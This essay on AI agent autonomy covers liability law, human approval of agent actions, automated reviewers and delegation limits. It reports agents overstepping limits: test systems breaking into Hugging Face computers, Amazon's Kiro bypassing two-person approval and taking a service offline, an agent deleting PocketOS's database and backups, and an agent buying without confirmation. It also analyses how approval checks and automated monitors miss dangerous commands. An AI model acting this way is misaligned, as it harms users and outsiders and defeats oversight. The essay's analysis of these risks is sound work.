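Legal liability often depends on what somebody knew or intended, so it can be hard to assign if the agent that caused the harm has no intentions. A company could replace an employee with an agent and then argue that nobody intended what the agent did. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) answer that the law has long had ways to deal with this problem. Courts can treat someone as if they had intended the foreseeable results of their actions, or compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they actually intended.

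Courts sometimes require proof of a person's real state of mind to protect human freedom. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin point out that an AI program has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so judges have no reason to extend the rule to it.

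Ayres and Balkin compare a company that uses AI to a principal, the legal term for someone on whose behalf another person acts. Principals are bound by contracts their agents make, and may be liable for supervising or training those agents badly. They add that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Model makers, companies that adapt models and companies that host them would each have duties that fit their role.

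Ayres and Balkin's proposal doesn't settle whether the bookkeeping firm must pay for the bakery's loss if the firm took reasonable care. An employer normally pays for a clerk's careless transfer even if it hired and trained the clerk well, and by that comparison the firm should pay for its agent's. But they also write that an objective standard for AI means a standard of reasonable care for the people and companies that use it. By that test, a firm that took reasonable care would owe nothing. The question will matter more as agents improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will happen despite everyone's care.

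Their essay is a proposal, and other lawyers prefer a different approach. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, but they don't want to make AI systems legal persons. The two approaches differ in how they describe what the system did, but under either one, a company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying that its software lacks a human mind.

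In 2024 Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy excluded applications after travel.

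The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) says the airline was in effect claiming that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and calls this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

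Moffatt never had to find out who built the chatbot or whose error produced the wrong answer. The same approach would let the bakery claim from the bookkeeping firm, which could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. This solves much of the problem of many hands for customers, because it leaves the parties that know how the system works to settle who was responsible.

The case is a modest precedent, though. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. The chatbot gave information rather than acting. The airline also already owed its customer a duty of care, whereas a stranger whose private email an agent has published may have no such relationship with anyone involved.

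California has gone further by passing a law, AB 316, that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

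The law rules out an excuse that Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace to two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call an agent autonomous because it runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for someone who governs themselves by moral principles, which an agent doesn't do.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but it doesn't determine who pays. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault. All five parties in the bakery's case could therefore go on blaming one another.

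The main dispute is likely to be over foreseeability. An agent can cause harm in a way nobody has seen before, and the developer may say it couldn't have foreseen that. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. The objection resembles the reply to Matthias. Anyone could predict that the agent would sometimes pay the wrong supplier, even if nobody could predict which suppliers it would confuse.

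The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used professionally, but excludes purely financial loss. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might have a claim, but the bakery would have to rely on other law. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, according to Medsker and Virmani.

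These rules work best for ordinary mistakes. Chesterman argued in October 2026 that the law can handle many of those, but that the questions become harder when people lose control of an agent after delegating a task to it. He cites the security tests that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI systems got into computers at Hugging Face and elsewhere. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

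Hugging Face didn't have to search through a chain of suppliers to find out whose system was involved in that incident, because OpenAI was running its own systems in its own tests. It is harder to establish whether reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. Even if the answer favors OpenAI this time, it might not next time, because a company that has publicly described one incident as a warning can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

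### Agents that leave safety to one another

Companies increasingly run teams of agents, in which one agent divides up the work and the others do the parts. A team can do harm that its members would have prevented working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. In one task, agents used 400 patient records to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then tested it on another 100 records.

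Under the instructions, the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the program could not meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

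With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

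The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for what happens when each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's lead, averaged over the models, was 24 points. It shrank to about four when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a repair.

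This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers didn't directly control those three behaviours. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models they were testing, to identify the behaviours in the transcripts. It had access to each program's safety results, which may have influenced its judgments even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained the gap only for Opus 4.7.

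Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Naming one coder as safety lead worked much better, though the results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out what the whole system had to achieve.

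The difference probably comes from what the lead was told and allowed to do. A coder assigned one module tends to stay within it, which is usually what its owner wants, since agents that go beyond their task cause other kinds of harm. The lead was assigned the whole program and could change any file, so fixing a fault in someone else's module was part of its job. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the safety document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems. It seems instead to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

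The agents carry no guilt for overlooking a dangerous program, and splitting the work among nine of them doesn't reduce the blame that belongs to people. The hospital that set up the team would answer for its program just as it would for one written by a single agent. But the study affects what counts as reasonable care. Now that researchers have shown how teams of agents neglect the overall result, a company has a weaker excuse for giving dangerous work to a team without assigning anyone to check what it produces.

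The remedy also didn't reduce autonomy. Srinivasan and colleagues gave one agent wider authority than before, and the programs became safer.

### Less autonomy or better liability rules?

Better liability rules would solve most of the problem of losses like the bakery's. If the firm that deploys an agent must refund its clients, it has a reason to decide sensibly how much autonomy to allow. Suppose one payment in 20,000 is lost and the average payment is $40,000. The expected loss is $2 per payment. A check that costs 50 cents per payment and catches nine errors in ten would prevent $1.80 of that loss, so a firm that must refund its clients would want it. If the clients bear the losses, the firm saves 50 cents per payment by leaving the check out.

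This kind of rule doesn't require a regulator to know the right level of autonomy, and it adjusts as agents improve. It should let an injured person claim from one obvious party, usually the company that deployed the agent, without having to prove which supplier was at fault. That company should be able to recover the money from a model maker or builder whose product was defective, but not to pass the loss on to an employee or customer who had no practical way to prevent it. The company also needs to keep records of what its agent did, or the parties will argue about causes without evidence.

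Liability works less well when the responsible party can't pay. A two-person company can release an agent that does millions of dollars of damage and then go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might refuse to cover an agent with unlimited access to accounts. Liability also fails when victims don't know they have been harmed, as can happen when an agent passes on their private details. And when an agent's error kills someone, compensation can't undo the harm to that person.

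In those cases, accountability does support setting limits in advance on what an agent can access and on irreversible actions. It also supports Bryson's condition that someone should be accountable for a system before it gets access to a credit card. But it does not support a general limit on autonomy. Victims are better protected when an agent runs unattended for a week and an insured company has agreed to pay for its mistakes than when an agent stops at every step for approval from an employee who will take the blame.

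## Does asking a person to approve the agent's actions work?

An approval step makes an agent safer only if the person approving catches the agent's errors. Much of the case for limiting autonomy depends on this, because Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous agents on the ground that people keep some control over them. A bookkeeper who approves every payment without looking has no real control, but may still be blamed when a client's money goes missing.

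Two of the four people who wrote that paper have since raised the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to supervise them. They still want people to supervise agents, but object that companies leave the checking to users without giving them the means to do it well.

### Why people approve bad requests

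Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it isn't always due to laziness. After an agent has paid 200 invoices correctly, a bookkeeper can reasonably expect the next payment to be correct too, and so reads each request less closely, including the one that names the wrong company. People are also more likely to agree with the agent's choice if they see it before looking up the supplier themselves.

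Approval works less well when the agent asks often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning that keeps reappearing, and that they don't always understand what they are permitting. An agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a session, and users who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop reading the requests.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch for trouble and take over when the automation fails. But operators stay skilled by doing the routine work, so they get less practice as the automation improves, and they still have to handle the hardest situations.

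Something similar could happen to a programmer who lets an agent write all the database code for a year and then has to judge whether one of its commands will damage live data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on experienced developers who had begun to assume that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of their other evidence for lost skills is preliminary, and a programmer who keeps writing some code by hand may lose little skill.

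In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used evidence of this kind to assess 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of an algorithm's decisions. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore help to legitimize flawed systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm by promising that a person will check it, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit both claims to public review.

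Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often can't refuse, whereas someone who uses an agent to sort their own files has chosen the risk. But his argument applies well to the bakery, which never chose the agent that paid its bills and might have felt reassured to hear that a bookkeeper approved each payment. His argument supports testing human oversight before relying on it, and researchers have begun to do that for agents.

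### What users do with approval requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. It is more telling that 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

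Experienced users rely more on automatic approval, but they also interrupt the agent more. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

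This explanation is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to notice. Interrupting also comes too late for an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. People also seem to supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. In other companies' use of Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

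Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by AI agents to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

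Yu and colleagues think reviewers were mostly falling into a habit, because trust in the agents alone would not have made them inspect the code less closely. However, comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, since careful reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The code may have improved, because developers updated all four main agents during the study, but the researchers had no measure of whether it did.

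### How many errors do reviewers catch?

To measure how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated reviewer, a program that uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

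The testers added almost nothing to the automated reviewer, stopping six of the 116 commands it let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have blocked 89.6%.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Users with their own data at stake would probably catch more dangerous commands. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to justify making the automated reviewer the default in its product. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine requests, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary users.

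People do better when checking is their whole task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm reviewed records of web searches that an agent had completed. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each and could use the web themselves. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

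That gain amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the only improvement with the new one was that they rejected two fewer right answers. The new display also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The size of that effect is very uncertain with so few participants, but a display that reassures people without helping them find errors could do harm.

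In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked an agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

Reviewers also miss many errors in work done by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, short training packages helped only modestly. However, an agent's supervisor may have many more requests to review than a peer reviewer does, and much less time for each.

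Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are bad, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones when checking 100 requests a day but only half when checking 1,000, because they pay less attention to each one. The reviewer would miss one bad request every ten days at the lower volume and five a day at the higher volume. Ten times as many requests would therefore lead to 50 times as many missed bad requests.

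### The missile alarms and the case for human checks

The best-known argument for human checks is that they have sometimes prevented disasters. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, but their footnote cites a 2019 UPI article that is mainly about an alarm on 9 November 1979. Both alarms happened, and readers can tell them apart using the declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

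In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off. An aide told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say other warning systems showed nothing. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's messages about missile launches, and bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines. Mitchell and colleagues' account mentions bomber crews, which matches the 1980 alarm, so the date they give is right but the footnote cites an article about the wrong incident.

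People recognised both missile warnings as false because satellites and radars, which were independent of the faulty displays, showed no launches. Somebody who approves an agent's payment often sees only the agent's own request, as if the officers had to judge the warning from the faulty display alone. The bookkeeper could judge the payment better if the same screen also showed the original invoice and the supplier's known account number.

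The alarms are still not entirely reassuring. On 3 June 1980, the alert lasted about half an hour even though the sensors showed no attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that if Soviet missile tests had coincided with an alarm, or if relations had been worse, officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

Human checks are also worth having when people and machines notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a human and a team of AI agents ran together. The human caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by some of the agents. But the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Human review can still be valuable at a low catch rate if nobody else would have caught those errors.

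Users also have preferences that no agent can look up. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Only the user could decide whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, and the participants who noticed the difference disagreed about which to use.

### Better uses of a reviewer's attention

When a person has to approve every action, most of their attention goes to harmless requests. Several other designs use that attention more carefully, but each misses different problems.

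| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before irreversible steps | The costliest mistakes, while the reviewer is still alert | Small reversible errors that build up, and steps the program wrongly treats as harmless |
| Review the plan | A misunderstood request or a bad approach, before any work begins | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and steps added later |
| Show what an action would change | Damage hidden behind an innocent-looking command | Changes that look normal but aren't what the user wanted |
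| Inspect a random sample afterwards | Recurring errors and the overall error rate | Most one-off errors, and any harm already done |
| Use an automated reviewer | Openly dangerous actions, with no loss of attention in long sessions | Actions whose danger depends on hidden effects or on what the user meant |

Asking for approval only before irreversible steps can help a lot, even if it doesn't reduce the total number of errors. In the illustration, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 daily requests are irreversible, and that these include five of the ten bad requests. A reviewer who checks every request and catches half of the bad ones lets through an average of 2.5 irreversible errors a day. If the reviewer checks only the 100 irreversible requests and catches 90% of the bad ones, the average falls to one every two days. The five reversible errors all go through, but someone can undo them.

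Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' use of its models were irreversible. However, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that it can be hard for an agent to determine which actions are consequential. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Fowler without requesting confirmation, as it was supposed to do. With a fixed rule in the payment software, such as holding every transfer to a new account, the model doesn't have to decide which actions need approval.

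Users give plans more thought than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users may have made some of those rejections because they changed their minds, not because they caught an error. But users can judge a plan without technical knowledge, because it describes how the agent will handle their request.

Another weakness of approval is that people often can't tell what a command will do. Showing them its effects deals with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or uninformed review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets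 the agent run whatever code the script contains.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested how much a report of a command's effects helps automated approvers. On one benchmark, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% to 18.8% with approvers that read only the command's text, and 6.7% with an approver that also received the report. On a set of dangerous tasks with harmless look-alikes, the approver with the report blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The approvers were programs, but a person who reads only the command lacks the same information.

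Checking a random sample of actions finds bad ones more slowly. If 1% of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are bad and an inspector carefully checks 50 at random each day, the inspector has about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad action on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. That is soon enough to discover that an agent keeps misfiling invoices, but too late to stop a particular $40,000 payment.

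Automated reviewers are already replacing much routine human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In an early test, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

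The 89% from the later experiment does not apply to every kind of danger either, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* tested the same product's automated reviewer on a set of harmful commands that often looked the same as safe ones. The reviewer blocked few of them, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. An automated reviewer is probably better than a tired person at catching obvious dangers, but neither is much use without information about what the command will do.

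Automated review and human approval can also work together. Claude Code now goes back to asking the user after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user sees few requests, and those are more likely to deserve attention. But fewer requests also give the user less practice at reviewing, which was Bainbridge's worry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping some decisions for people so that they maintain their skills. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. This test would supply the evidence that Green wanted before anyone relies on human oversight, and a company could run it in a few weeks with its own staff.

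## Which limits follow from these reasons, and when could they be lifted?

Human approval is only one way to limit an agent, and it protects against some dangers much better than others. The four main reasons for limiting agents support different limits, so evidence that justifies lifting one limit may be irrelevant to another.

| Reason | Limits it supports | What they could mean for the cancelled flight |
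|---|---|---|
| Errors add up over long tasks | Shorter runs, with checks along the way | The agent finds flights and stops until the passenger has picked one |
| Mistakes and oversteps hurt users | Reversible actions and spending caps | It buys only refundable fares and never spends more than $600 |
| Outsiders can hijack the agent | Least privilege, with private data kept apart from untrusted text | It can read the airline's messages but not the rest of the mailbox |
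| Nobody clearly answers for the damage | Logs and a named responsible party | The company that runs the agent records every action and has agreed to pay for mistakes |

Some limits guard against more than one danger. An agent that can't access the calendar can't move a meeting, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. But a limit that works against one danger may do little about another. A check every fifty steps won't stop an attacker who needs only one step, and a spending cap won't stop the agent from publishing a private email from the user's friend.

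Checks and shorter runs reduce autonomy directly because a person regains control more often. The other limits mostly let the agent keep working unattended, but within narrower bounds. Security and harm to users are therefore mainly reasons to restrict what an agent can do and, to a lesser extent, reasons to make it stop and ask.

### Does any reason support a ban on building?

All the limits in the table apply when someone uses an agent, but Mitchell and colleagues want to ban building fully autonomous ones. Compounding errors and harm to users don't support such a ban, because an agent that fails on a laboratory's isolated machine doesn't harm any users. Accountability doesn't support it either, since the laboratory is an obvious party to hold responsible.

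Security comes closest to justifying a ban on building agents, because an agent that writes its own code might find a way out of its isolation. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's security tests shows that a system can harm outsiders even while a company is only testing it. That is a good reason to regulate how laboratories test agents, for example by requiring machines with no outside connection. It would justify a ban on building them only if isolation kept failing or companies tended to release whatever they built.

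*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may usually outweigh the benefits, but describes two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent doing work so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

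### Levels defined by the user's role

The essay uses "fully autonomous" differently from Mitchell and colleagues. Its five levels depend on what the user still does, so an agent can reach the top level without writing any code.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called on, and may suggest actions | Plan the work and make all the important decisions |
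| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse, and choose beforehand what needs approval |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

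The essay recommends the operator level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level for work with many small decisions. It also proposes that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which each agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. To help determine an agent's level, testers could run it without human help, then gradually add help until its success rate reached a chosen target.

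But a success rate doesn't reflect how much failures cost. If the target were 90%, an agent that rebooked 95% of trips without help would qualify for the observer level whether its mistakes cost $50 or $2,000. Such a certificate would therefore need to come with limits on access and spending.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents should have to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. A bad suggestion is only annoying if a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, but without that review every failure has consequences. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its sandbox, as regulators do for aircraft. American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error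 per billion flight hours.

The proposal depends on the reviewer catching mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so an agent with an inattentive reviewer needs to be nearly as reliable as one with no reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues also don't say what the minimum scores should be, and no single number would suit every task.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

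Suppose a successful run is worth B to the user and a failed one costs L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an unattended run is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L/(B + L)

If the agent saves a traveller $20 worth of time, and a mistake wastes a non-refundable $2,000 fare, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. If the fare is refundable and a mistake costs only $50 in fees and trouble, a success rate of about 71% is enough.

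Making actions reversible can therefore matter more than improving the model. With non-refundable fares, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would lose the traveller an average of $182 per trip. Raising its success rate to 98% would cut the average loss to about $20. Switching to refundable fares would instead produce an average gain of $13, even with the success rate still at 90%, though a surcharge of more than $13 would turn that gain into a loss.

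The formula compares an unattended run with leaving the task undone, but the traveller could also check the agent's choice before it pays. An agent can therefore be worth using long before it is reliable enough to run unchecked. Suppose a check takes $1 worth of time and catches half the mistakes. If a mistake costs $50, checking is worthwhile until the agent succeeds 96% of the time. If a mistake costs $2,000, that threshold rises to 99.9%.

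L covers only what the user loses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, an agent exploring a booking system removed another person from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user. The user lost nothing, so the run could count as a success by the user's own calculation. Liability rules can correct this by making the user, or the company that runs the agent, pay for other people's losses.

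An average cost can also hide a rare disaster. If 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $50 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,050 and the threshold rises from 71% to 98%. Somebody who has seen 100 failures has a 90% chance of having seen only $50 ones, and would then probably keep using the lower threshold. A loss that bankrupts its victim is worse than the average suggests, because later successes can't make up for it.

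When nobody can estimate L, a flat rule may be better than a formula. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) tells software teams not to use an agent if its actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if nobody can verify the outcome, even if the task otherwise suits an agent. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid an agent to send even a trivial email, because sending can't be undone, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how much harm a disaster they have never seen would do.

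### Bounded delegation

Narrow access also reduces L, since an agent can't damage what it can't reach. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a way to build such limits into a company's software. Programs that act for a user commonly carry a token, a digital pass whose contents stay fixed once someone has issued it. In the system that Ibrahim and Li designed at Huawei, the software works out an agent's authority afresh each time the agent tries to open something. A user can limit a delegation in several ways:

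- Scope: the agent gets only some of the user's files or powers.
- Conditions: the delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as on the company's own network.
- Time: it expires at a set moment.
- Depth: the agent may pass its authority to other agents only a set number of times, or not at all.

In their example, a user named Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour and places its session in the engineering department's area. The agent can open an engineering folder if Bob could open it himself, his delegation is still valid, and the agent has an active session in that area. The agent loses access when the hour is up or someone removes the session. With a depth limit of one, the agent could enlist a helper agent, but the helper could not enlist another. Every permission traces back to a person, which also helps with accountability.

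An incident at Amazon illustrates why a narrow scope is useful. According to Wang and colleagues, the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, deleted an environment to rebuild it, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. With bounded delegation, the engineer could have let the agent edit the faulty code but not delete anything.

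Such a scheme is better at controlling which resources an agent can reach than what the agent does with them. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that constraining everything an agent might do is hard, and that limiting its access to resources is easier. An agent with permission to read a contract can still misread it, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use whatever permissions it has.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" that covers actions as well. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refuses or refers the matter to a person. The more serious an action is, the more certain the system must be that the action is authorised. People approve the rules once instead of approving every action. But an agent's own confidence is a poor guide on open-ended work, so for serious actions the boundary should depend on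 something the software can check, such as the price of a ticket.

### The case against limits

Limits slow work down. If a person spends 20 seconds on each request, approving 1,000 requests a day takes five and a half hours, which may be more time than the agent saves. Limits also keep some useful tools from being built, and this loss is harder to see.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses this second kind of cost with an economic model of websites that can ban agents from their customers' accounts. If a site can ban any agent at will, users and agent makers invest less, because they may lose what they spent on making an agent work there. If users have an unlimited right to bring agents, agent makers spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer certification, under which a site would have to admit agents that met set standards but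 could refuse others. The standards could require, for example, that the user has authorised the agent, can revoke its access and can audit what it does. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it explains the incentives but doesn't measure the size of the losses.

Another objection is that people make mistakes too, so agents shouldn't have to be perfect. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chatbot by adding up the time, inconvenience and expected failures for each. The same method works for comparing an agent with a clerk. Suppose the agent saves $20 of the clerk's time, and a mistake costs $2,000 whoever makes it. The agent is then the better choice unless its success rate is more than one percentage point below the clerk's. If the clerk gets 97% of cases right, an agent that gets 96.5% right is good enough. The earlier formula required 99% because it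 assumed the alternative was to leave the work undone, which is rarely an option when a company has bills to pay.

If the agent is more accurate than the clerk, high stakes can even be a reason to use it. This is a strong objection to limits that demand more of agents than of people. But the comparison has to include the worst failures as well as average accuracy. An agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in about nine seconds, and few clerks could do that much damage before a colleague noticed.

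Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form that failures take rather than whether they happen. They sorted their incidents into 12 types of failure and found every type at both low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, the typical problem was an unnoticed error in finished work, while at high autonomy it was often an action that nobody could stop in time. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy.

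The incident database doesn't show that lower autonomy fails to reduce harm, because it leaves out the runs that went well. A type of failure could appear at both high and low autonomy and still be ten times as common at one of them. The different forms that failures take also favour some limits, because a reader can catch a false citation in a report before relying on it, but nobody can undo a deletion after nine seconds.

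Even a sensible voluntary limit may not last if, as Mitchell fears, customers leave a cautious company for a faster rival. A rule that makes every company pay for its agent's wrong purchases would remove some of the rival's advantage.

### What would justify lifting each limit?

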